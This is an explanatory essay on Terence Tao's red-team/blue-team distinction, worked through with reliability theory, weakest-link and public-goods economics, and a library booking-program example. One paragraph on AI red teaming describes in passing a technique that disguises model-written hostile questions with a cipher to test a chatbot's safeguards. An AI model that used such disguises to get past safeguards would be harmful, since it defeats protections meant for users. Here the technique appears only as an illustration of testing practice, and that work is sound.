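# Red teams and blue teams as dual tasks: weakest links, additive findings and the triage of unreliable reports

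## What do a red team and a blue team each do?

In computer security, a blue team builds and defends a system, and a red team looks for ways to break it. The blue team writes the code, sets the passwords and permissions, watches for intruders and repairs what fails. The red team plays the attacker, with the owner's consent, and tells the blue team what it found. Other work divides similarly, as when an author drafts and an editor objects, or a programmer writes code and a tester tries to make it crash. In July 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used this distinction to suggest that someone who makes many mistakes may do more good looking for flaws than building. He mainly had AI tools in mind, but the reasoning applies equally to people.

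### From war games to chatbots

The colours come from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces them to Kriegsspiel (German for "war game"), a tabletop simulation by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, and dates the Prussian army's adoption of it to 1812. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red meant the Soviet Union and blue the United States. After US intelligence agencies failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Department of Defense set up formal red-team units to prevent similar oversights and created training centres such as the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth. By then a red team could work by challenging its own side's assumptions, without simulating an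 enemy.

In computer security, the term "red team" still implies an enemy. The team simulates an adversary's attacks so that defenders can find out which defences work in real operation, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025). *Red Team Methodology*, from the US government laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, defines red teaming more strictly as "authorized, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes". "Adversary-based" means that the team takes account of a particular attacker's motives, goals, knowledge, skills and tools. A team that models a resentful employee starts with a valid password and a good idea of where the valuable files are, while a team that models a distant criminal gang starts with neither. Sandia also points out that red teams learn from every assessment, which is usually welcome but means that they can't play quite the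 same adversary a second time.

The blue team has advantages of its own. Google's *The evolving role of the red team in the era of agentic security* lists two: defenders know their own environment, and they can target their own systems with any tool an attacker might use before the attacker does.

AI developers use "red teaming" more loosely. Much of what can go wrong with generative AI systems, which produce text, images or video, has nothing to do with break-ins. For example, a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice to somebody who asked in good faith. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events, describes how practitioners adapt military and security methods to these systems without having settled basic matters such as when to red-team and who should take part. Members of the public may spend an afternoon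 typing provocations into a chatbot. In another kind of exercise, a developer has a language model without safeguards write hostile questions, disguises them with a cipher, and records how the product responds. Organisers often leave the purpose vague, and exercises differ in what they test and what decisions follow.

An afternoon of provocations would not count as red teaming under Sandia's definition, because it doesn't model a particular adversary. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming becomes more effective when people recognise it as a branch of the older security practice, adapted to AI's vulnerabilities.

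The broad sense of both terms is enough for Tao's argument. In that sense, a blue team builds, defends or argues for a system, and repairs it. A red team looks for flaws in what the blue team has made. Either team may consist of people, programs or both.

Real teams often mix the roles, and security staff call a group that does both jobs a "purple team". In SC Media's *Red and blue teams have changed*, a practitioner advises staff to switch sides occasionally, so that attackers learn how defenders hunt for intruders and defenders try detecting the latest attacks.

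### Ten reports on one program

A red team produces a list of reports, and much of the argument depends on how useful such a list is. A *report* is an unchecked claim that a flaw exists. Suppose ten testers each send in one report on a library's booking program, and the library's programmer checks them all. Seven of the reports describe flaws that the program does not have. One tester correctly reports that the password-reset page accepts any code, so a stranger can take over any reader's account. The other two correctly report that the same error page displays the version number of the server software, which helps an attacker slightly.

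A report that is confirmed when checked is a *finding*, so the programmer has three findings. *Severity* is how much harm a flaw can do if the blue team doesn't fix it. It is high for the reset page and very low for the error page. The later of the two reports on the error page is a *duplicate*, a true report of a flaw that somebody has already reported. The programmer learns nothing new from it, but the tester who sent it made no mistake.

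*Precision* is the share of reports that turn out to be true. Here it is 3 out of 10, or 30%, counting the duplicate. *Detection rate* is the share of existing flaws that a reviewer or method finds. It can't be calculated from the ten reports alone, because it also depends on the total number of flaws. If the program has five flaws, the testers have together found two of them, or 40%. In ordinary work nobody knows the total, so researchers who want to measure a detection rate plant flaws themselves or use an old version of a system whose flaws have since been discovered. The two measures can differ widely. A tester who submitted only the password report would have a precision of 100% and a detection rate of 20%.

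*Triage* means sorting reports by truth, novelty and severity to decide which get attention, and in what order. Without it, the programmer reads the reports in the order they arrive. If the password report comes ninth, the programmer reads eight others first, at least six of them false. Good triage puts the password report at the top, combines the two reports on the error page into one item further down, and minimizes the time spent on the seven false ones.

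### Tao's five claims

Tao made the argument in a thread of three posts on Mathstodon, a social network server popular with mathematicians. The grugq (2025), a pseudonymous security writer, reprinted the opening in a newsletter a few days later, and qsort quotes the central sentences in *The Dual Roles of Blue and Red Teams in Cybersecurity*. Tao says the blue team is "more obviously necessary", since without it there is no product, but he considers the red team just as essential because insecure systems can do so much damage. Mathematicians would call the two tasks "dual", their word for two problems or structures in which a statement about one translates into a statement about the other.

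On the blue side, Tao's claim is that a team's output is "only as strong as its weakest link". A house with a securely locked door and an open window is an insecure house. The good lock may even make matters worse, because it gives the owner a false sense of security. (Defences that an attacker must pass one after another are a different case.)

Contributions to a red team, by contrast, "can often be additive". Findings are *additive* when the value of a set of them is the sum of their individual values. Tao gives the example of a report that contains a serious vulnerability and a trivial one, which is more useful than a report of the serious one alone. In the library's case, the warning about the version number doesn't make the warning about the reset page less useful, and the programmer can fix both.

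Tao cautions that too many poor reports can draw attention away from critical problems. If the library had received three hundred reports, with the same two flaws among them, the programmer might have given up before reaching the one about passwords.

Tao concludes that unreliable contributors may be more useful on the red side of a project than on the blue. One bad component from a builder can make the whole system insecure, while a bad report from a critic takes time to read but leaves the system unchanged. The conclusion holds only if unreliable critics add to the work of reliable ones rather than replace it, and if more experienced members of the red team can filter the unreliable critics' reports.

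Tao's last claim is that the blue team can accommodate unreliable builders too, provided that the red team is competent enough to catch almost all of their errors. For example, a careless programmer may write the booking program if good testers check every part of it before it goes online. The standard is demanding because, by the weakest-link claim, a single missed error may be enough to let an attacker in.

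Tao (2025) extends the distinction beyond security in the second post of the thread, first to software, where writing new code is the blue task and testing it the red one, and then to mathematics. In mathematics, the blue team proposes speculative ideas for solving a problem. The red team checks the arguments for formal errors and raises heuristic objections, which are reasons to doubt that an approach can work, whatever the details. Tao calls the two groups "optimists" and "pessimists", has played both parts, and finds that the strongest collaborations have roughly equal numbers of each. The RSA cryptosystem, which protects much internet traffic, came from a partnership in which Ron Rivest and Adi Shamir proposed schemes and Leonard Adleman's main job was to break them.

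Mathematics also offers an unusually clear example of a red team's success. In 2011 Edward Nelson announced a proof that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, contradict one another. Hardly any mathematician expected this to be true. Klowden and Tao (2026) recount in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that critics settled the matter by pointing out one subtle flaw, which Nelson readily accepted, and he withdrew the claim.

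In the third post of the thread, Tao observed that many proposed uses of AI tools were blue-team uses, such as writing code. Since the tools of mid-2025 were unreliable and opaque, Tao thought it might be better to have them criticise human experts' work without replacing it. Tao had found them useful for commenting on text, arguments, code and slides, and had tried them on the thread itself.

Klowden and Tao apply the point about unreliable builders to AI. For the medium term, they consider AI relatively safe as a reviewer of human work but unsafe as a builder wherever its output goes beyond what the red team can verify. (They also count maintenance as a red-team task, though security teams usually leave it to the blue team.) One reason for this limit on building is that errors in AI-generated mathematics can be hard to see. Experienced mathematicians can often tell from what Klowden and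 Tao call the "smell" of a human proof that something is wrong before they find the mistake. An AI-generated proof can look flawless and still rest on a blunder that a human mathematician would have unlearned early in training, such as the assertion that all odd numbers are prime.

The red team in this rule can be a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Klowden and Tao use Fermat's last theorem to show what such a program can miss. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians often state it for "natural numbers" and assume that these start at 1. An AI that starts them at 0 can "disprove" the theorem, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The proof assistant will certify the result because every step is valid, even though the statement is not the one Fermat made. Under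 the rule, a mathematician with a proof assistant can leave the steps of a proof to an AI, but somebody still has to check that the statement being proved is the intended one.

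## In what sense are building and attacking dual tasks?

"Dual" has an exact meaning in reliability theory, the mathematics of how the condition of a system's parts determines whether the system works. In that sense, a builder who must keep every part working and an attacker who must break only one have dual tasks. Tao's other claim, that findings are additive, doesn't follow from the definition.

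### Structure functions and their duals

A system has components numbered 1 to *n*, and xᵢ is 1 if component *i* works and 0 if it has failed. The *structure function* φ(x) takes the list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and equals 1 if the system works and 0 if it has failed. Griffith, who follows the standard account by Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan, requires that repairing a component never make the system worse and that every component make a difference in at least one situation. Huseby and Dahl (2022), in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, build most of the theory on the first requirement alone.

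A *series system* works only if every component works, so its structure function is the product x₁x₂…xₙ, which equals the minimum of the xᵢ. A *parallel system* fails only if every component fails, so its structure function is 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), which equals the maximum of the xᵢ.

The dual of any structure function is

φᴰ(x) = 1 − φ(1 − x),

where 1 − x is the list x with every 1 changed to 0 and every 0 to 1. The formula reverses the meaning of success twice, once for the components and once for the system. An attacker looks at a system in just this way: a broken lock is a part that has done its job, and a break-in is a success. As Huseby and Dahl put it, the dual system functions if and only if the original has failed.

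Take three pages of the library's booking program: the login page, the password-reset page and the page that lists a reader's loans. Suppose that a stranger who breaks any one of them can read private records. The program is then a series system, with

φ(x) = x₁x₂x₃.

Replace each xᵢ by 1 − xᵢ:

φ(1 − x) = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃).

Subtract the result from 1:

φᴰ(x) = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃).

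This is the formula for a parallel system, where xᵢ = 1 means the stranger has broken page *i*. If the stranger has broken only the reset page, x is (0, 1, 0) and φᴰ is 1 − (1 × 0 × 1) = 1, a successful attack. The attack fails (φᴰ = 0) only when x is (0, 0, 0). Breaking any one page is enough for the attacker, so the builder must secure all three. Taking the dual a second time gives back the original system.

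Mixed systems work the same way, with every "and" and "or" swapped. Suppose the records stay private if their encryption holds, or if both the login page and the reset page hold. An attacker must then break the encryption and at least one of the pages.

Duality alone doesn't make attacking easier than building. Suppose three servers vote on every request and the majority decides. The library needs two honest servers and an attacker needs two corrupt ones, so their tasks have the same structure. In general, if a system needs *k* of its *n* components, an attacker must break *n* − *k* + 1 of them. In Tao's argument, the attacker's advantage comes from the series arrangement. Huseby and Dahl show that, for any given state of the components, no system does worse than a series system or better than a parallel one, apart from systems that always work or never do. The weakest-link claim therefore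 describes the worst arrangement for the blue team and the best for the red team.

### Path sets and cut sets

A *path set* is a set of components that can keep the system working by themselves. A *cut set* is a set of components whose combined failure brings the system down. A set of either kind is *minimal* if dropping any member leaves a set that is no longer of that kind. The builder needs one path set to stay intact, and the attacker needs to break every member of one cut set.

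Marichal (2014), in *Structure functions and minimal path sets*, works through a system of four components whose minimal path sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. To bring it down, an attacker must break at least one component in each of these pairs. In symbols, the attacker must satisfy

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₃ or x₄),

which is the dual of the original system. Breaking 2 and 3 is enough, as is breaking 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. Breaking 1 and 4 is not, because 2 and 3 still form an intact path. The minimal cut sets are therefore {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, and these are also the minimal path sets of the dual. The exchange holds for every system, which is why *Characterization of system signatures* (2012) describes the dual as "some sort of mirror system". Tao used the same image when introducing the two teams, in the passage that the grugq reprinted.

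A series system with 20 parts has one minimal path set, which contains all 20 parts, and 20 minimal cut sets of one part each.

Huseby and Dahl write the structure function in two equivalent ways:

- the maximum, over all minimal path sets, of the minimum within each one;
- the minimum, over all minimal cut sets, of the maximum within each one.

The second version generalises Tao's weakest-link rule. A system is as strong as its weakest cut set, and a cut set is as strong as its strongest member. This reduces to Tao's rule when each minimal cut set has only one member. Tao's rule fails for layered defences because their cut sets are larger.

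The two teams also need different amounts of knowledge. Finding all the minimal path and cut sets of a large system takes a great deal of computation, and nobody has the full list for a real program. A red team doesn't need the list, because one cut set is enough for a break-in. A blue team that wants a guarantee must either know every cut set and protect at least one member of each, or find one path set and ensure that all of it holds.

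### Every attack or some attack

In logical terms, the builder claims that *for every* attack, the system withstands it, and the attacker claims that *there exists* an attack that the system does not withstand. Each claim is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true.

An attacker's claim that a system can be broken is easier to establish than a builder's claim that it is secure. The attacker needs only one successful attack that somebody else can repeat. A builder whose system has survived a thousand attacks has shown only that it survives those thousand. To establish the builder's claim, somebody must try every possible attack or prove that none of them can succeed. Nobody has done either for most software, so the claim that it is secure remains a conjecture.

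In game semantics, logicians treat this opposition as a game in which a *verifier* defends a sentence and a *falsifier* attacks it. Where the sentence contains "every", the falsifier picks the object to consider, and where it contains "some", the verifier does. The sentence is true if the verifier has a strategy that wins whatever the falsifier does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* traces the modern form to Leon Henkin in the late 1950s and Jaakko Hintikka soon afterwards, though Charles Sanders Peirce had already explained "every" and "some" by who chooses the object in an 1898 lecture.

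In the game for "the system withstands every attack", the red team is the falsifier, and its choice of attack decides the game. Security staff often aim for the weaker claim that every attack has some response that contains it. In that game, the red team picks an attack and the blue team picks a response after seeing it. Hintikka negated a sentence by having the players exchange roles, which gives the dual game. For sentences in ordinary first-order logic, the game always ends after a finite number of moves, so one player must have a winning strategy. For a large program, though, the teams may not know which of them has it.

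### The two formulas with numbers

If components fail independently, the chance that a series system works is the product of its components' chances of working. A program with 20 parts, each sound with probability 0.99, is sound throughout with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

Reviewers looking for a flaw form a parallel system, because the flaw escapes only if all of them miss it. If five independent reviewers each catch a given flaw with probability 0.3, they all miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so at least one catches it with probability of about 0.83. This is almost the same as the overall success rate of builders who get each part right 99% of the time, even though each reviewer misses 70% of flaws.

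The formulas respond very differently to one more contributor:

| | All parts sound | Given flaw caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 parts at 0.99; five reviewers at 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Add a part at 0.99; add a reviewer at 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Add instead a part at 0.5; add a reviewer at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

Adding a good part lowers the first figure slightly and adding a bad one halves it, but adding a reviewer, however bad, can't lower the second figure. This difference is the mathematical basis of Tao's advice about unreliable contributors, although the table leaves out the time somebody must spend on a poor reviewer's false reports. The table also assumes that parts fail independently and that reviewers miss flaws independently, which is doubtful when one careless programmer wrote several parts or when all the reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

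### Minimum, maximum and sum

Tao begins the sentence about additive findings with the word "Dually", as qsort quotes it. Strictly, however, the dual of a minimum is a maximum:

1 − min(1 − x₁, …, 1 − xₙ) = max(x₁, …, xₙ).

If an attacker needs only one way in, their success can be measured by the maximum over their attempts. *Why Information Security is Hard* supposes that Windows 2000, with 35 million lines of code, had a million bugs, of which perhaps 1% were critical to security, which would leave 10,000 openings. An attacker who has found one that works gains little from a second.

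Tao's example needs a sum instead of a maximum. Suppose the finding about the library's reset page is worth 10 and the finding about the version number is worth 1. Under the maximum, a report of both is worth 10, the same as a report of the serious flaw alone. Under the sum, it is worth 11, which fits Tao's statement that the fuller report is more useful. The sum describes a report written for a builder, who has to repair both flaws.

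How good a review is can depend entirely on the function used to judge it. Suppose the program has ten flaws, and the five reviewers together catch each one with probability 0.83, independently of the other flaws. They are almost certain to find at least one, which is all an attacker needs. On average they find 8.3, a good result for a builder who measures success by the number of repairs. The chance that they find all ten is only 0.83¹⁰, or about 0.16, so a builder who needs a program with no flaws will probably not get one.

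Economists distinguished the three functions long before Tao's thread. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* separates systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort, on the least effort anyone makes (the weakest link), or on the greatest (the best shot). Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* considers how to balance effort between programmers and testers. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, while testing "might depend on the sum of everyone's efforts". As more people join, systems that depend on the weakest link become less reliable, while those that depend on total effort become more reliable. The summary suggests that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers.

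That is close to Tao's conclusion, and it also assumes the sum from the start. The results of reviewers' work may not add up even if their effort does. If five reviewers each have a 1% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that at least one catches it is 4.9%, close to the sum of 5%. If each has a 30% chance, the sum is 150% but the actual chance is 83%, because several reviewers often catch the same flaw.

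The value of repairs may not add up either, even when every finding is true and new. It depends on how the flaws do harm. Suppose that the reset page and the error page are the library program's only flaws, and that the library measures a repair by the harm it prevents:

| How the flaws do harm | Repair reset page only | Repair error page only | Repair both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does its own harm, 10 and 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
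| One attacker uses the worst flaw left | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Any flaw left allows the full harm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Only the first row is additive. In the second, repairing the reset page alone cuts the harm from 10 to 1, and repairing the error page alone prevents no harm because the attacker still has the better route. Tao's example still holds in this row, since repairing both flaws prevents more harm than repairing only the serious one. But repairing both prevents 10 units of harm, while the separate repairs prevent 9 and 0. The example therefore shows that a trivial finding can add value to a serious one, but not that their values are additive.

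In the third row, the weakest-link rule holds literally, so a program with one flaw left is as insecure as a program with two. Finding one of the two flaws then has no value until somebody finds the other. The strictest reading of Tao's claim about builders therefore contradicts the claim about critics, if both teams measure value by the harm that remains. The two claims are compatible when flaws differ in severity and each does harm of its own, which is often the case. Whether this is true of a given system depends on its flaws and its attackers, so a claim that the values of findings add up has to be supported by facts about both.

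## When is a system only as strong as its weakest part?

Readers of Tao's post soon objected to the claim that a blue team's output is only as strong as its weakest link. One pointed out that a corridor with strong and weak doors is as strong as its strongest door, because a burglar has to get through every door. Another rightly defended Tao's example of the locked door and the open window, which are side by side, so a burglar who can't open the door can climb in through the window.

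### Side by side or in a row

Barriers that guard alternative ways into a house form a series system for its owner, because a burglar needs only one of them to fail. Barriers that the burglar must pass in turn form a parallel system, because any one of them can keep the house safe. The terms are confusing because most people would say that doors in a row are "in series". In reliability theory, the terms describe which combinations of failures cause harm, not how the barriers are laid out. Two barriers are in parallel if an attacker who has beaten one still has to beat the other, and in series if not.

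O'Reilly's *Rule of the Weakest Link*, an extract from a security textbook, gives an example of alternative routes into a system. Attackers won't bother with a slow attack on a heavily protected password file if they can walk into an assistant's office and find the password written on a desk.

How exactly the two readers' rules hold depends on what "strong" means. Take two doors and a burglar who knows the building:

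| Strength of the two doors | Side by side | In a row |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed to open them: 3 and 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Minutes needed to open them: 3 and 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Chance that each holds: 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Both rules hold exactly only in the first row. In the last row, where the doors fail randomly and independently, the corridor is stronger than its strongest door and the house is weaker than its weakest entrance.

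Most real systems combine the two arrangements. Suppose a stranger can get at the library's private records in two ways. The website asks for a password and then for a code sent to the reader's phone, and each check keeps the stranger out with probability 0.9. The stranger can also telephone the help desk and ask for a new login, which the staff refuse with probability 0.8. Assume that the stranger tries both routes and that everything fails independently. The website lets the stranger in only if both its checks fail, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so it holds with probability 0.99. The records stay private only if the website and the help desk both hold, which has probability 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. The library can then compare improvements:

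| Change | Chance that the records stay private |
|---|---|
| None | 0.792 |
| Strengthen the password check from 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.799 |
| Add a second check at the help desk that works half the time | 0.891 |
| Encrypt the records in a way that stops half of all intruders | 0.896 |

Making the password check ten times less likely to fail raises the chance that the records stay safe by less than one percentage point. Adding a poor second check at the help desk raises it by about ten points. Equally poor encryption adds slightly more because it lies behind both routes. Tao's rule works here if the library applies it to whole routes instead of single barriers. The help desk is the weakest route, and the chance that the records stay safe can't exceed 0.8 until somebody improves that route or puts a barrier behind it.

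Security staff often say that defenders have to be right every time and attackers only once. APNIC's *Defenders have to be right 100% of the time* (2019), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry, recommends that defenders assume the attacker is already inside and look for blind spots that would let the attacker reach a goal from there. The saying applies to a perimeter with many entry points, where one unguarded entry is enough to let an attacker in. But if an intruder must also move between machines, find the data and copy it out, and any alarm would end the attack, the intruder has to avoid detection at every stage.

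### Barriers that fail together

Extra barriers help only to the extent that they fail separately. Two barriers that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time if they are independent. If one flaw accounts for nearly all the failures of both, they fail together nearly 10% of the time, and the second barrier adds almost no protection. The library's password check and phone code would share a flaw if both relied on the same faulty login software, or if one careless employee could switch both off.

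The cases in between follow from a simple model. Suppose a shared flaw disables both barriers with probability *c*, and otherwise each fails independently with probability *p*. For each barrier to fail 10% of the time overall, *c* + (1 − *c*)*p* must equal 0.1. Both fail with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*²:

| Chance of the shared flaw | Each barrier fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% |
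| 1% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 9% | 10% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A shared flaw with a 1% chance of occurring causes only a tenth of each barrier's failures, but it almost doubles the chance that both fail. Five independent barriers that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in 100,000 attempts. If they share the 1% flaw, they all fail together at least once in 100 attempts, and the library can't lower that minimum by adding more barriers with the same flaw.

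As the middle column shows, each barrier's failure rate is the same in every row, so testing barriers one at a time cannot reveal which row describes the system. A red team has to attack the whole route to find out.

A shared cause of failure has the opposite effect when an attacker has alternative ways in. If two entrances each fail 10% of the time, at least one is open 19% of the time when they fail independently, but only 10% of the time when they always fail together.

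### Who should make the effort?

Economists came to the weakest-link rule by studying who pays for public goods. A public good, such as a flood defence, benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it, so each person is tempted to "free ride" and leave the work to others. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, which applies when each person looks after one link of a chain, the smallest contribution determines the amount available. The best-shot rule applies when many people pursue a single prize of overwhelming importance to them all, and the amount then depends on the largest contribution.

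Hirshleifer showed that people tend to provide too little under all three rules, but the shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and larger under the best-shot rule. Nobody can free ride under the weakest-link rule, because a person who neglects their part reduces everyone's protection, including their own. Under the best-shot rule, one person's success makes everyone else's effort unnecessary, so each person hopes that somebody else will make the effort. Hirshleifer used the weakest-link result to explain why people behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each member doing their duty.

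Varian illustrates the three rules with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the total work of its builders. If the enemy attacks at the lowest point, it depends on the least work any builder did, and whatever the others built above the height of that point is wasted. If there are several walls, only the highest may matter.

In Varian's model, each person weighs the benefit of a working system against the cost of effort. For example, suppose two programmers each gain 10 if a program works, and that it works with probability 1 − e^(−F), where F is the sum of their efforts or the smaller of the two, depending on the rule. A unit of effort costs the first programmer 1 and the second 2. The program then works with these probabilities:

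| | Each programmer chooses alone | A manager maximises their joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Weakest link | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Under total effort, the first programmer works up to 0.90, beyond which another unit would cost more than it brings in. The second does nothing, because the total is already past 0.80, where they would have stopped. Under the weakest link, the second stops at 0.80, and the first gains nothing by going further. In general, reliability depends on the person with the most to gain relative to cost under total effort, and on the person with the least under the weakest link.

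When reliability depends on total effort, the manager gives all the work to the programmer who can do it most cheaply. When it depends on the weakest link, both programmers must do the same amount, which makes reliability more expensive. Varian reaches a similar conclusion about legal liability. Under total effort, fining the person who could have prevented the failure most cheaply is enough, but under the weakest link a court has to set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls below it.

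If both programmers had a cost of 1, the weakest-link row would read 0.90 in both columns, so two equally motivated people would need no manager. This agrees with Hirshleifer, but it holds only if they settle on the best of many possible outcomes. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither gains by doing anything. Varian shows that people avoid this outcome when they act in turn and can see what those before them did.

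Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory with players who acted in turn. As predicted, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, though their design favoured cooperation. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, proved that when people know only their own costs, even the best weakest-link outcome is inefficient. Programmers who can't tell how much care their colleagues took are in a similar position.

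Varian adds an attacker in a separate model, where the system's chance of working depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If defence costs less relative to its benefits than attack does, the attacker makes no effort and the defender makes just enough to deter an attack. If attack costs less relative to its benefits, the defender has to make the maximum effort. How strong the weakest link must be therefore depends partly on what attackers stand to gain.

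### Multiplying skill

Varian's rule takes the minimum of people's efforts, while in reliability theory the chance that a series system works is the product of the chances that its parts work. Kremer (1993) built an economic theory on this multiplication in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction.

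Kremer defines a worker's skill *q* as the share of a product's maximum value that survives, on average, after the worker has done a task. With *n* tasks, expected output is proportional to q₁q₂…qₙ, so small differences in skill produce large differences in output. Like the program with 20 parts, a chain of 20 tasks keeps 82% of its value if every worker has a skill of 0.99, but only 36% at 0.95. Kremer offers this as one reason incomes differ so much between countries. In the theory, adding workers also can't make up for low skill, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

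Kremer's main prediction for managers is that good workers belong together, because a good worker adds most where the rest of the work is already good. Suppose four programmers write two programs of two parts each. Two of them each get a part right with probability 0.9, and the other two with probability 0.5. If the two good programmers work together, the expected number of working programs is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.06. If each works with a weak one, it is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90.

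The order of the tasks matters when somebody can discard faulty work between stages. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. Suppose an assistant succeeds half the time and the master 90% of the time. If the assistant starts 100 canvases, 50 reach the master, who finishes 45. If the master starts 100, 90 reach the assistant, who also finishes 45. The output is the same, but the second arrangement takes twice as much of the master's time. Skilled workers therefore belong at the later stages, where a mistake ruins more of others' work.

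Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If their mistakes have shared causes, a series system succeeds more often than the product of their individual success rates, for the same reason that two entrances are safer when they fail together.

The minimum and the product also differ in which repairs help. If a system has two parts that work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, improving the stronger part achieves nothing under the minimum. Under the product, raising the stronger part by 0.1 takes the system from 0.45 to 0.50, and raising the weaker part by 0.1 takes it to 0.54. The same improvement helps more in the weaker part, but if nobody can improve that part, work on the stronger one is still useful.

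### A software team with weak members

Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules in a team of AI agents in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (May 2026). They call the weakest-link rule the "short-board effect", after a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest board. The effect is hard to test on human teams, because researchers can't easily measure each member's ability or swap one member while keeping everything else the same. They can do both with language models.

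Five agents, acting as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester, had to write the video game Snake. The engineer and the tester could pass the code back and forth for up to five rounds. The researchers measured completion as the share of six required functions that the game had, and ran each version of the team about ten times. With Alibaba's Qwen Plus in every role, the team completed 100% of the functions, compared with 95% for the best model working alone.

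The researchers then gave one role at a time to a weaker model, Qwen1.5 32b. A weak engineer reduced the completion rate to zero. A weak agent in any other role lowered the rate, but not to zero. A weak architect also raised the cost substantially.

Next, they weakened the roles cumulatively, starting with the product manager. A team with several weak members did worse than a team with just the worst of them, so performance didn't depend only on the weakest member. Multiplying the shares of performance left after each single replacement predicted the results well. For instance, if a weak product manager alone left 80% of the original performance and a weak architect alone left 70%, the prediction for a team with both would be 56%.

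The evidence for the product rule is limited. The researchers added weak members in a fixed order, and only the teams with two and three weak members tested the rule for completion rates. The first team had only one weak member, so there was nothing to multiply. The fourth and fifth included the weak engineer, whose effect was zero, so the product was zero whatever the other members' effects were. Xu and colleagues report consistent results with other models, but the task was still one small game.

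They also suggest that a manager who can't improve a weak member might strengthen the others instead. Under the product rule, this helps when the architect is weak, but it can't compensate for an engineer who contributes zero.

### One wrong sign

A mathematical proof is perhaps the clearest series system, since it establishes its conclusion only if every necessary step is valid. Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, connects this with the way mathematicians have traditionally worked, in small groups of experts who review one another's work and need a high level of trust. Long proofs demand great care. If each of 1,000 steps is right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, the whole proof is right with probability of only 0.37. (Checking every step by machine removes most of this risk.)

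On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on, and the correct steps in the three manuscripts could not make up for it.

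The other two manuscripts also illustrate a shared cause of failure. All three papers could fail at the same point, so a reader would have been mistaken to count them as three separate pieces of evidence. Two proofs of one theorem by unrelated methods would instead form a parallel system, in which the theorem would stand if either proof was right.

The release as a whole was not a series system, because an error in one of the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawal matters to another only if the second relies on the first. Each piece of a blue team's output can therefore be only as strong as its weakest step, and the output as a whole can still lose little when one piece fails.

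### Can a strong part do harm?

Tao warns that a strong component beside a weak one may be worse than useless because it can create a false sense of security. This doesn't follow from reliability theory, which assumes that improving a component never makes a system worse. Any harm has to come from what people do when they trust the strong component.

Suppose a house has a window and a door that each keep burglars out with probability 0.5. If they fail independently, the house is safe with probability 0.25. Replacing the door with one that holds with probability 0.9 raises this to 0.45 and cuts the chance of a burglary from 0.75 to 0.55. The owner's expected loss still rises if, feeling safer, the owner keeps at least 37% more valuables in the house. The chance of a burglary rises if the owner becomes so careless about the window that it holds less than about 28% of the time. Either could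 happen, but a better door doesn't necessarily lead to such large changes in behaviour.

O'Reilly describes a mix of strong and weak measures as "often the fatal mistake" that lets attackers in. The password on the desk shows that a strong measure can be useless when there is an easy way round it. It would show that the strong measure does harm only if the office would have been more careful with its passwords had the file been less well protected. APNIC notes that an organisation may have bought the tool that would stop an attack but not yet installed it, or its staff may miss the tool's alert among thousands of false ones. Anyone who counts such a tool as a working barrier will overestimate the system's strength.

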